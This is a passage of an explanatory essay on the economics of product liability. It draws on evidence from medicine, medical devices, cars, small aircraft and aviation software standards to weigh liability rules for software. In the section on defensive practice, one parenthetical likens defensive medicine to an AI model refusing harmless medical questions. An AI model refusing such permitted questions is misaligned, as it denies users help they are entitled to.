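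This is a serious argument against strict liability when a product replaces something dangerous. According to the preprint, road accidents killed 32,999 people in the United States in 2010, so a long delay to a much safer car could lead to many deaths. The argument is weaker when the existing alternative is already safe. If a hospital has to wait another year for a chatbot that gives drug doses, its nurses will keep looking doses up in a reference book. The model also leaves out rivals that might launch first, and safety in the model improves through spending rather than experience on the road. The negligence rule does well there partly because the court knows which standard to set, which is hardest to know for a new technology.

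### Is product liability worth its cost?

Shavell, whose model explains the advantages of strict liability, later became one of the best-known critics of product liability. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), he and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued that its benefits may be smaller than its costs for many widely sold products. Companies already have reasons to make such products safe, because accidents drive customers away and regulators set standards. Many victims also have insurance that covers at least part of their losses. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that a victim receives.

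Suppose that in the example, a failure leads to $50 million in compensation and another $50 million in legal costs, which the two sides share equally. A strictly liable vendor still chooses basic testing, but the total expected cost is now $10 million: $2 million for testing plus 8% of $100 million. Without liability, and with customers who can't judge quality, the vendor does no testing and the total is also $10 million, so legal costs cancel out the whole benefit of better testing.

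If thorough testing costs only $3 million, the vendor chooses it and the total cost under strict liability falls to $6 million, while the total without liability stays at $10 million. Cheaper testing strengthens the case for liability, even with high legal costs, but it doesn't settle the choice between strict liability and negligence. A perfectly applied negligence rule that required only basic testing would also cost $6 million, because a vendor that met the standard would face no lawsuits. Real courts make mistakes, so some vendors that met the standard would still be sued. Shavell expects negligence to produce fewer cases than strict liability but more expensive ones, and doesn't think theory can show which rule costs less to run.

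John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. (Zipursky and Chinmayi Sharma later proposed product liability for insecure software.) They argued that Polinsky and Shavell had generalized too broadly from studies of a few products, that regulators miss dangers, and that insurance leaves many victims with unpaid losses. They also objected to judging the law only by its costs and benefits, because tort law gives injured people a right to hold the company that wronged them accountable. Polinsky and Shavell answered that their scepticism was justified and that they had not called for an end to all product liability.

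The objection about rights is a reason to compensate the patient injured by the pump even if the payment makes no manufacturer more careful. It gives less support to truly strict liability, since a vendor that took every reasonable precaution has arguably wronged nobody. To predict how vendors would build and test, Polinsky and Shavell rightly ask how much liability would add to the pressure from customers and regulators. The answer depends on the product. American regulators review infusion pumps before they go on sale, but nobody has to approve a payroll program, and its buyers can't easily judge its quality. Extra liability might therefore change testing more for payroll programs than for pumps, even though pumps are far more dangerous.

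## What has liability done to safety and innovation in medicine?

Economists know more about the effects of liability in medicine than in software, because hospitals, insurers and regulators have kept records of injuries and lawsuits for decades. The evidence covers two sets of rules that people often confuse. Doctors are liable for negligence, judged by the standards of their profession, while companies that make devices and drugs are subject to product liability.

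Kamp and Geer's clause 2 resembles the rules for manufacturers but is harsher because it doesn't require a defect. The Biden administration's "duty of care" and Musser's malpractice standard for software are closer to the rules for doctors. The main medical studies compare more liability with less, not strict liability with negligence, so they provide more evidence about how people react to lawsuits than about which rule is better.

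### Defensive practice

Doctors who fear lawsuits may practise defensively, taking precautions that protect them without helping the patient much. One doctor might order a scan that is almost certainly unnecessary, so that nobody can later ask why there was no scan. Another might turn away a patient who needs a risky operation. (An AI model that refuses harmless medical questions does something similar.)

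In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied all elderly Americans in the public Medicare programme who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. State reforms that directly reduced liability pressure on doctors and hospitals, such as caps on damages, lowered medical spending by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

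The American military offers a cleaner comparison. Active-duty personnel could not sue over treatment at a military hospital, but their relatives could, as could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When the military closed a base hospital, soldiers nearby had to go to civilian hospitals and gained the right to sue. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these differences and found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital stays by 5%, again without measurable harm to patients. Much of the reduction seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, which also describes the overall effect on American health spending as limited.

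These results concern cost more than safety. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether a greater risk of being sued goes with better care. The table shows its counts. Some studies appear in more than one row because they measured several outcomes.

| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability risk | Limited or partial association |
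|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

A review by Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the medical journal JAMA, argued that the review's method may have made an effect harder to find. The review combined subtle changes in state law with other measures, such as insurance premiums and past claims. Doctors often have an incomplete understanding of the law and don't respond to actual differences in their legal exposure. If they never notice a reform, comparing care before and after it reveals little about whether liability deters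 poor care.

This objection has some force, and it limits what we can learn from the review about software. Most doctors carry insurance that pays the damages, and few follow changes in tort law. A large software vendor has lawyers who follow them, so it is likely to respond more than doctors do, though it might produce defensive paperwork as easily as better tests.

The content of the legal standard may matter more than the size of the damages. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) studied changes in how states define negligence by doctors. It found evidence that care may improve when the law starts to require a higher clinical standard, but no sign that care got worse after states capped damages or relaxed the standard. For software, this gives some support to Dempsey's idea of a written floor specifying what vendors must do. Raising the damages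 for breaching a vague duty might achieve less.

### Monitoring patients under anaesthesia

Anaesthesia is the usual example of malpractice claims leading to safer care. In the early 1980s, Harvard's hospitals insured themselves against malpractice, so they paid for their own anaesthetists' accidents. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1986) set out the hospitals' new monitoring standards. According to a newsletter's summary of the paper the following year, a committee examined past claims and incidents because the hospitals' insurer had asked which accidents were preventable.

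A committee member recalls in PSQH's *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership* that the chairman, John Eichhorn, got access to closed malpractice claims and summarised them for the others. The most important problem the cases shared was inadequate monitoring of the patient. The committee wrote minimum standards that most anaesthetists probably already met, such as staying in the room and checking blood pressure regularly. It kept them modest so that influential older colleagues would accept mandatory rules. The abstract of *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the expected resistance never came. It also says the standards might help counter the "explosive increases" in lawsuits and premiums.

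The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards in 1986. Its committee had studied files from insurers, including Harvard's, according to APSF, a foundation for safety in anaesthesia. The standards required a device that measures the oxygen in the gas going to the patient. According to APSF's *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, they only "encouraged" pulse oximetry, which measures the oxygen in the patient's blood through a clip on the finger.

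Some insurers then offered discounts to doctors who went further. From July 1990, an Alabama insurer cut premiums by 20% for anaesthetists who agreed to use pulse oximetry and a carbon dioxide monitor and to document their use. But APSF's *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* reports that claims and premiums also fell in Colorado, where the main insurer had guidelines but offered no discount. The Alabama discount may therefore have rewarded a change already under way.

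It is hard to prove that the standards saved lives. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* reports that Eichhorn counted 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia in more than a million cases at the nine Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Only one came after the standards took effect in mid-1985. If accidents had continued at an even pace, about three would have happened after that date, so the difference could easily be chance. A randomised trial of pulse oximetry with 20,802 patients found no difference in hospital deaths, but it was far too small to settle the question, because at the Harvard rate only about 0.2 accidents of this kind would be expected among that many patients.

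Liability was also only one of several pressures. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* lists others, including Jeffrey Cooper's research on anaesthetic errors in the late 1970s, better monitoring devices, and a 1982 television documentary about deaths under anaesthesia. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. At most, the history shows that lawsuits gave an insurer a reason to ask what was going wrong and gave the committee detailed cases to learn from.

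Software insurers have no comparable files on ordinary malfunctions. Contracts that cap damages and send disputes to private arbitration keep most failures from becoming claims that anyone could study. More liability would produce more claims, but engineers would learn little from them unless insurers shared them, as Harvard's insurer did with Eichhorn's committee.

### Device makers during a lawsuit

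*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines how lawsuits affect medical device manufacturers, following 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. The data include 215,483 individual suits, filed against 16 of the companies and combined by federal courts into 37 large proceedings.

While a proceeding was active, the company was about 40% less likely to submit a new product of the same type to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. Without litigation, a company submitted a new product in such a category in 37% of years. Over a typical seven-year proceeding, it would therefore have submitted new products in about 1.6 of the years instead of 2.6. Competitors selling the same type of device also slowed their submissions, by about half as much.

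The damage was narrow and temporary. Companies didn't slow down in other product categories, even closely related ones, and they kept applying for patents. The rate of new products returned to its earlier level around the second year after the litigation ended.

One reason to delay a redesign is that plaintiffs may use it as evidence that the old design was defective. US states differ on whether courts admit this evidence, and lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit. A software vendor that delayed a security patch until a seven-year case was over would leave every customer exposed. The EU's Directive reduces this problem, because a better version alone doesn't prove that the earlier one was defective.

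Devices that companies introduced during or after litigation appear to have been safer. They had fewer reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and a smaller share of those reports involved injury or death. While they were being sued, companies also filed more patents that mentioned safety or failures. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so lower use of the new products could explain some of the decline in reports.

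They also found that lawsuits depend on public information about failures. Between 1999 and 2019, an FDA programme let some manufacturers report problems in quarterly summaries, and the agency kept 5.8 million of these reports out of its public database. Public reports were associated with more litigation, but hidden reports were not. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the public database for cases. A liability law for software would probably need a similar public record, although companies might report less if they knew a report could lead to a lawsuit.

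### What changed after Riegel v. Medtronic?

In 2008, the Supreme Court held by 8 to 1 in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that the FDA's premarket approval of a medical device protects its manufacturer from many suits under state law. The FDA requires this approval for the riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators, and manufacturers must provide scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling covers claims for strict liability, implied warranty and negligence when they would impose requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them.

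The ruling doesn't protect manufacturers whose devices reach the market through a lighter process, in which they show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most infusion pumps go through this process, so the patient with the tenfold overdose could still sue the pump maker.

Manufacturers seem to have responded to their new protection. In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) found that after the ruling, approvals rose in high-risk product categories compared with low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which is consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over devices with premarket approval fell compared with those over other risky devices, and that the remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with fewer new products. Galasso and Luo suggest that these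 suits more often concerned manufacturing errors than design, and so gave companies less reason to delay a new design.

More new devices can mean better treatment or more dangerous products, and approval counts can't show which. *Riegel* is good evidence that manufacturers respond to liability, but weak evidence about whether patients gained. Device makers shielded from lawsuits by *Riegel* also still had to pass a thorough official review, while a payroll vendor given the same immunity would face no such review.

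### Overdoses from CT scanners

Manufacturers can also become more careful without any change in the law. In October 2009, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had reconfigured a CT scanner, which combines X-rays from many angles, and nobody had noticed the effect on the dose. The FDA eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It found that the manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had broken no rules, but it suggested improvements to the machines.

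*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for controlling radiation with patents for other features of the same kinds of machine. After 2010, patents for radiation control rose by about 110% relative to the others. FDA submissions for new radiation devices rose by about 30% relative to other devices, and the increase came from products whose summaries mentioned the radiation dose.

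Many of the new features were simple software checks, such as a display of the dose and an alert when it passed a set limit. Others required more work. Engineers had known since the 1970s how to build images from much less radiation, but processing one slice of an image originally took 45 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Faster computers had made the technique more practical, and manufacturers invested heavily in it after the accidents. It can reduce the dose by up to 90%, though at first radiologists found the images harder to read.

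Galasso and Luo attribute these changes to publicity, which made doctors, patients and hospitals more afraid of radiation. Use of high-radiation scans fell by about 20% relative to low-radiation X-rays, and hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. Avoiding lawsuits was one reason for a hospital to want a safer machine, but liability rules stayed the same, so the study can't measure their effect.

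The scanner case fits the lemons argument about software quite well. Once buyers knew of the danger and could ask for a lower dose, manufacturers competed to provide it. Software buyers usually have no figure like the dose to compare. The case also shows that a known safety measure can go unused for years until someone has a reason to pay for it.

### Why DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

Liability did the most damage when it reached a company that had little control over the product. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. Surgeons liked the implants at first, but later found that many were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sought compensation from DuPont, which had supplied a plastic for the implants.

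Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from them. It faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit.

After lawsuits over jaw implants, DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, after similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Makers of unrelated products, such as pacemakers and heart valves, began to have trouble getting materials.

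Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Suppose that implant makers differ in how much they would pay for a unit of plastic, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a price p, a share 1 − p of them buys. Making the plastic costs nothing, but each unit brings an expected liability of l. The supplier chooses p to maximise its profit,

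(p − l)(1 − p)

which gives a price of

p = (1 + l) / 2.

Without liability, the supplier charges 0.5 and half of the implant makers buy. If the liability, l, is 0.6, the supplier charges 0.8 and only a fifth of them buy. Once l reaches 1, no implant maker will pay enough to cover the liability, so the supplier leaves the market. It loses little by leaving, because it sells the same plastic to many other industries. Sales for implants came to about 0.005% of suppliers' revenue from other uses.

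Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures might have discouraged inventors. Relative to other devices, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% after 1990, and applications to the FDA for the riskiest types of implant fell by about half. Foreign implant makers, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, had a much smaller decline, so the shortage of materials probably explains much of the fall. The plastics companies' own innovation did not decline.

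Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year. They call the figure illustrative, and it doesn't fully count the benefit of avoiding implants that would have failed. But patents declined at every level of quality, so the withdrawal evidently removed good ideas as well as bad ones.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which lets a supplier get out of a lawsuit early if its material wasn't defective and it took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patents recovered within about four or five years. Implant companies had also been looking for other suppliers, so the Act may not fully explain the recovery.

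American law already gave suppliers like DuPont a good defence before 1998, and DuPont had told implant makers that they were responsible for testing. DuPont won the trials with these protections, but the trials were still expensive. A similar exemption for suppliers of software components would have to let them leave a case before their legal fees exceeded what they had earned from the component. Exempting suppliers also means that nobody compensates an injured patient if the implant maker is bankrupt, unless the law requires the implant maker to carry insurance.

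### Vaccine compensation

Liability also led two of the three American makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough to leave the market, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). In the mid-1980s, parents were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the vaccine. The remaining manufacturer estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

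The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a compensation programme to replace most of these suits. An injured person first files a claim against the government rather than the manufacturer, and need not prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. The programme presumes that the vaccine caused any injury that is on an official list and appears within a set time after vaccination. For other injuries, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine was the cause. The Act limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000, and a tax on each dose pays for the awards. People who reject the programme's decision can still sue the manufacturer on some grounds, such as a contaminated batch, but *Bruesewitz* ruled out claims over the vaccine's design.

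The programme protects the supply of vaccines and makes it easier for some injured people to get compensation. It gives manufacturers little reason to improve safety, because the tax on a dose doesn't depend on how many injuries a company's vaccine has caused. The job of improving safety falls to the FDA and to public health agencies that track side effects.

Manufacturers did invest more in new vaccines around this time. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which linked a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials to three policies, including the compensation programme. The other two increased demand for vaccines, so the result can't isolate the effect of protection from lawsuits.

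A fund for software failures could compensate people like Delta's stranded passengers without a long lawsuit. But to improve testing, it would have to charge each vendor based on its record of failures, as the Alabama insurer based anaesthetists' premiums on how they monitored patients.

### When does liability improve safety?

Before the implant study, the evidence suggested that liability encourages innovation on average. A study of large American manufacturers in the 1980s found that companies with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. In other work, Galasso and Luo found that device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, probably because doctors there had less reason to buy safer equipment. These results seem to differ from the DuPont case because of who gets sued and what that company can do about the danger.

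Liability is most likely to improve safety when the company that pays the damages can afford them, controls the design, and could feasibly make it safer. The device makers in the litigation study mostly fit this description, and their later products appear to have been safer. Patients also need to be able to trace their injuries to the product, and public reports of failures make this easier.

Galasso and Luo say liability instead drives suppliers out when three conditions hold. The supplier is a large company that sells a general-purpose input to many industries and can easily drop the riskiest one. Its customers in that industry are often small firms that would go bankrupt after a serious accident. And nobody can estimate the risk well enough to insure it or divide it by contract. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where start-ups might face this problem.

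Suppose an AI developer charges a medical start-up two cents for each answer about a drug dose. If one answer in ten million led to a $1 million injury, the expected liability would be ten cents per answer, five times the price. A hospital might pay twelve cents for a useful answer, so a developer that knew these numbers could raise its price and keep selling to medical customers. If it thought the risk might be anywhere between one in a million and one in a billion, it might refuse those customers, as DuPont did.

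An AI developer has much more influence over the final product than DuPont, which sold a plastic and had no special knowledge of jaws. A developer can test its model on thousands of dosage questions before selling it to a medical company, and retrain it when it gets them wrong. Full immunity like that in the 1998 Act would remove a reason to do this work. The Act's distinction is still useful for the author of a small open-source library inside the same medical product, who may not know that the product contains it.

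## What has liability done to the design of machines, cars and aircraft?

Makers of machines, cars and small planes have faced strict product liability for about half a century, so their engineers have had far longer than programmers to adapt to it. For RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983), George Eads and Peter Reuter studied the early effects by interviewing product-safety officials at nine large manufacturers. Eads and Reuter concluded that liability strongly influenced design decisions, but they summed up its signal to engineers as a very vague "Be careful, or you will be sued."

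The companies responded mostly with new procedures. They set up safety offices outside the design teams, held formal reviews of new designs, and analysed how a product might hurt someone, including someone who misused it. They also kept records of this work, partly to show a jury that they had taken a danger seriously. Such records can also help plaintiffs, as a vendor's test reports can.

Engineers learned much less from the lawsuits about what to change. Suppose a company sold a metal press in 1960, the owner removed its guard, a worker lost a finger in 1980, and the company settled for $200,000 in 1983. By then the company had redesigned the press twice. The settlement doesn't show whether a $500 switch that stops the press when the guard is off would have satisfied a jury, or whether another jury would have found the original design acceptable. *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business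 Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998) called the liability system "haphazard as a deterrence mechanism".

Software vendors could learn somewhat more from liability claims than manufacturers of machines, cars and aircraft do. Engineers can often use a crash log to find the faulty line within hours, and the vendor is usually still selling the same program. But vendors would learn just as little from a settlement about how much testing is enough.

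### Liability and research spending

A 1987 survey of 101 senior executives at large American companies found that liability had led over half the companies to add safety features and about a fifth to decide against introducing a new product. Executives may exaggerate either effect, so spending data are a useful check.

*Product liability, research and development, and innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compares American manufacturers' liability costs with their research budgets, both as a share of sales, using data from the early 1980s. Companies with higher liability costs did more research, except at very high costs, where the relationship reversed. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending by 15%, so a company that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research spent 2.3%. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes,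 which makes sense if companies were worried about design-defect suits. By the mid-1980s, ten industry groups were at or near the point where more liability would reduce innovation.

These figures measure research rather than safety, and some of the causation may run the other way. Viscusi reports in his later article for the Cato Institute that industries with many patents have high liability costs relative to sales, but concedes that cause and effect are hard to separate. He also argues that unpredictable awards leave companies unsure which safety investments are worthwhile, much as Eads and Reuter had found.

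Most software vendors pay so little for malfunctions today that they are probably far below the point where liability starts to discourage research. A moderate increase might therefore lead to more work on safer designs. Uncapped liability under clause 2 of the Kamp–Geer proposal could push some vendors past that point.

### Did lawsuits make cars safer?

Carmakers face pressure from regulators, buyers and juries, and all three pressures grew at about the same time. Peter Huber and Robert Litan published several attempts to separate their effects in *The Liability Maze* (1991).

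John Graham, a Harvard policy researcher, looked for an effect of liability on road deaths between 1950 and 1988. According to Polinsky and Shavell (2010), he found essentially none and concluded that any benefit was too small to detect in national data. But he used a weak measure of liability, the number of reported court decisions each year on whether cars protected people well enough in a crash. If the law worked so well that carmakers settled every claim, this measure would show no liability at all.

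Graham's five case studies are more informative. One covers the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. After wide publicity, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, and stricter fuel-tank rules took effect in 1977. Ford also modified older Pintos that the new rules didn't cover, although plaintiffs might have used the change against it. The others cover Ford transmissions, the Jeep CJ's roll bar, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles.

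In all five cases, Graham found that manufacturers had acted mainly to protect their reputations and because regulators pressed them. He judged that every improvement would eventually have come without liability, but that liability was enough by itself to produce some of them, or at least made them happen sooner. Making a repair sooner prevents injuries that would have happened during the delay.

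The evidence that regulation made cars safer is clearer than the evidence that liability did. Polinsky and Shavell cite one study that found safer car design after 1966 greatly reduced occupants' death rates, and another that credited new car regulations with saving as many as 9,200 lives.

Consumers can react faster than either, though not always accurately. Audi's American sales fell by 69% in three years after reports in the mid-1980s that its cars accelerated on their own, but a government study later blamed the drivers. Consumers can also reward real improvements. Their demand led carmakers to fit electronic stability control, which reduces skidding, before regulators made it compulsory.

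Lawsuits add to this pressure by attracting publicity. FEE's *Book Review* (1992) quotes Graham's view that bad publicity is often "the most significant contribution of liability to safety". The review also cites an estimate that liability had added several hundred dollars to the price of an average car. It reports that some car executives, like device makers, worried that a safer design would be used against the old one in court. Ford's decision on the older Pintos shows that this fear didn't always prevent safety improvements.

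If much of liability's effect on design comes from publicity, confidential arbitration weakens that effect further, because other customers never learn of the failure. The finding that liability was unnecessary for car safety may not apply to payroll software, which has no regulator like NHTSA.

### What liability did to small planes

Small aircraft are the best evidence that liability can have bad effects. Plane makers' costs for defending and paying claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Robert Martin, a lawyer for the industry, estimated that liability added $70,000 to $100,000 to the price of a light plane.

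Martin also compared fatal accident rates, which fell steeply from 1950 to 1969, before strict liability applied to these manufacturers, and more slowly from 1970 to 1989. The decline might have slowed anyway, since the easiest improvements usually come first, so this isn't strong evidence that liability did harm. But if liability was making planes much safer, a ninefold increase in costs should have produced some visible benefit.

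Liability may have made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new planes, which kept people in old ones. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes a 90% fall in sales of new planes to liability costs, and estimates that the resulting ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built planes, which are even more dangerous. Recession, high interest rates and a large stock of durable used planes also hurt sales, so liability probably wasn't the only cause. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model of self-driving cars, a higher price likewise keeps people in the older, more dangerous product.

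Even without lawsuits, plane makers had a reason to compete on safety, because pilots study the safety records of the planes they fly. Cirrus, for example, became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes partly by fitting them with a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground.

### The 1994 Act as an experiment

By 1994, Cessna had stopped making small piston-engined planes and Piper had gone bankrupt. Planes last for decades, and a manufacturer could face a suit over almost any plane it had ever built. That year Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most product liability claims against the maker of a small plane 18 years after its delivery to the first buyer. The Act covers planes with fewer than 20 seats that don't fly scheduled passenger services. Exceptions include cases where the maker hid safety information from the Federal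 Aviation Administration (FAA) or the victim was on the ground. A replacement part gets its own 18-year period.

The Act created an unusually good natural experiment. A change in liability normally alters the behaviour of both makers and users, so it is hard to tell which group caused a change in accidents. But the planes that lost liability coverage had left the factory at least 18 years earlier, so the maker could no longer redesign them. If the accident rate of these planes changed when the right to sue ended, users had probably changed their behaviour.

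In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used this cut-off to study accidents. "Moral hazard" is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the loss. They drew a sample of 20,000 planes from records covering more than 210,000 between 1982 and 2003. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the Act, while allowing for each plane's model, age, year of construction and approved uses. An earlier version with the same title, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), describes the method in detail.

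Ending the maker's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6% in the published version of the study, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The 2008 version estimated a reduction of about 11%, from roughly 74 accidents a year per 10,000 planes. At that starting rate, the published estimate means about ten fewer accidents a year per 10,000 planes.

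Two checks in the 2008 version make the result more convincing. Helland and Tabarrok found nearly the same reduction when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the Act, and no reduction when they pretended that the Act had passed in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a similar estimate, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

Owners seem to have become more careful and flown less. They retired old planes sooner, made fewer night flights, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. Helland and Tabarrok estimated these habits among all pilots by looking at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since those could happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In that group, recent inspections became 14.5% more common. Accidents without a mechanical failure, the kind pilots can do most to prevent,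 fell notably.

Somewhat surprisingly, the right to sue affected how people behaved even when they were risking their own lives. But most of the changes were small precautions, and part of the reduction came from people flying less, which is also a loss.

The study's findings apply to software more narrowly than its headline suggests. It measures only how users responded, and can't show whether liability makes a manufacturer design its next plane more carefully, because new planes still carry 18 years of liability. Helland and Tabarrok also warn that users of other products might respond differently, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of safety information.

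The result does support reducing compensation when a software customer could easily have prevented the loss, as Mortenson might have done by checking its bid after the error messages.

A time limit like the Act's would also suit old software that its maker no longer controls, provided that each update restarted the limit, as happens with replacement parts. A vendor that still updates its program every month would then get no protection.

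### Engineers who sign their work

Civil engineers don't have to rely on verdicts to learn how careful to be. American states license professional engineers, usually after a degree, two exams and about four years of supervised work. A licensed engineer must put a personal seal on the plans for many public structures, and can lose the licence if the work is incompetent.

In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A change to the steel rods that held up the walkways had doubled the load on a critical connection, and the drawings carried the engineer's seal although nobody had properly checked that connection. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers, a penalty that, unlike a company's damages, insurance can't cover.

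Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and other states later allowed it. A national exam followed in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it when the examining body decided to drop it after April 2019.

Few software engineers needed an engineering licence. Most states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so even most mechanical and electrical engineers in industry work without one. A software company could ship a program without a licensed engineer, and few customers asked for one. Applicants for the licence also had to pass a general engineering exam, which for years tested subjects such as thermodynamics that few programmers use.

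The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computer scientists, raised a deeper objection in 1999, when it decided that licensing software engineers was premature. It argued that nobody had established which knowledge and methods would make software reliable, so a licence would give the public false assurance. A structural engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold and add a safety margin, but a programmer has no comparable way to check a million lines of code, where one wrong character can cancel the benefit of a thousand correct lines. Programs also change every week and contain components written by people the signing engineer has never met.

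This argument was good in 1999 but is somewhat weaker now that formal verification has become cheaper. An engineer could reasonably sign a statement that a proof covers the dose calculation in a pump, but signing for an entire operating system would still mean very little.

### Building codes

Officials can enforce a building code without judging whether an engineer was competent. Dempsey modelled his list of unacceptable software flaws on these codes. A local authority adopts the code, officials review the plans, and inspectors visit during construction, all before anyone can occupy the building. A typical American code requires a guard rail at least 42 inches high beside a high drop in a public building, which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

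Some governments already apply the same approach to connected devices. Since April 2024, Britain has prohibited manufacturers from selling consumer devices with a universal default password. An inspector can check compliance with that rule in minutes, but could not check compliance with a rule that software must be "free of serious bugs". A code therefore works only for dangers that someone has found a simple way to test for.

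### Certification and DO-178C

Aviation has the most extensive checks on products before use. A company must get a type certificate from the FAA for a new aircraft design, and official investigators examine every civil accident. Federal law bars the investigating board's conclusions from damages suits, which lets the board look for causes without deciding who pays.

Most aircraft manufacturers develop onboard software to DO-178C, a standard that the non-profit RTCA published in 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way of showing that software is safe enough. A manufacturer first asks what would happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed. The answer determines the software's level and how many objectives the developer must meet.

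| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition in a decision, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous, with possible serious or fatal injuries | 69 | Each decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major, with possible injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Each statement in the code |
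| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

The developer then writes down what the software must do, breaks this into detailed requirements, and links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Anyone can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that still need tests and code that should not be there because no requirement calls for it. At level A, someone other than the author must verify that the work meets 30 of the 71 objectives.

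Developers write the tests from the requirements rather than from the code. They then measure how much of the code the tests exercise, and have to explain or fix whatever the tests miss. Suppose an infusion pump should stop if its door is open or the dose is above the limit. Level B needs two tests, one where the pump stops and one where it keeps running. A developer could satisfy that by opening the door for the first test and never testing the dose limit. Level A needs three tests: one with the door closed and a safe dose, one with only the door open, and one with only the dose too high. If the programmer had left out the dose check, the third test would reveal it.

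All this gives an engineer far more guidance than "be careful", but it still depends on correct requirements. Boeing designed software for the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software used only one sensor at a time. After false readings, it repeatedly pushed the nose down on two planes, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The code met its requirements, but Boeing had misjudged how dangerous a false activation would be and how quickly pilots would respond.

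Few if any fatal airliner crashes have come from code that failed to follow its requirements. Backup systems, trained crews and accident investigations also contribute to that record, so nobody can say how much of it is due to DO-178C. Following DO-178C is slow and expensive because even a small change means finding every affected requirement and repeating the relevant tests.

### Which control suits which software?

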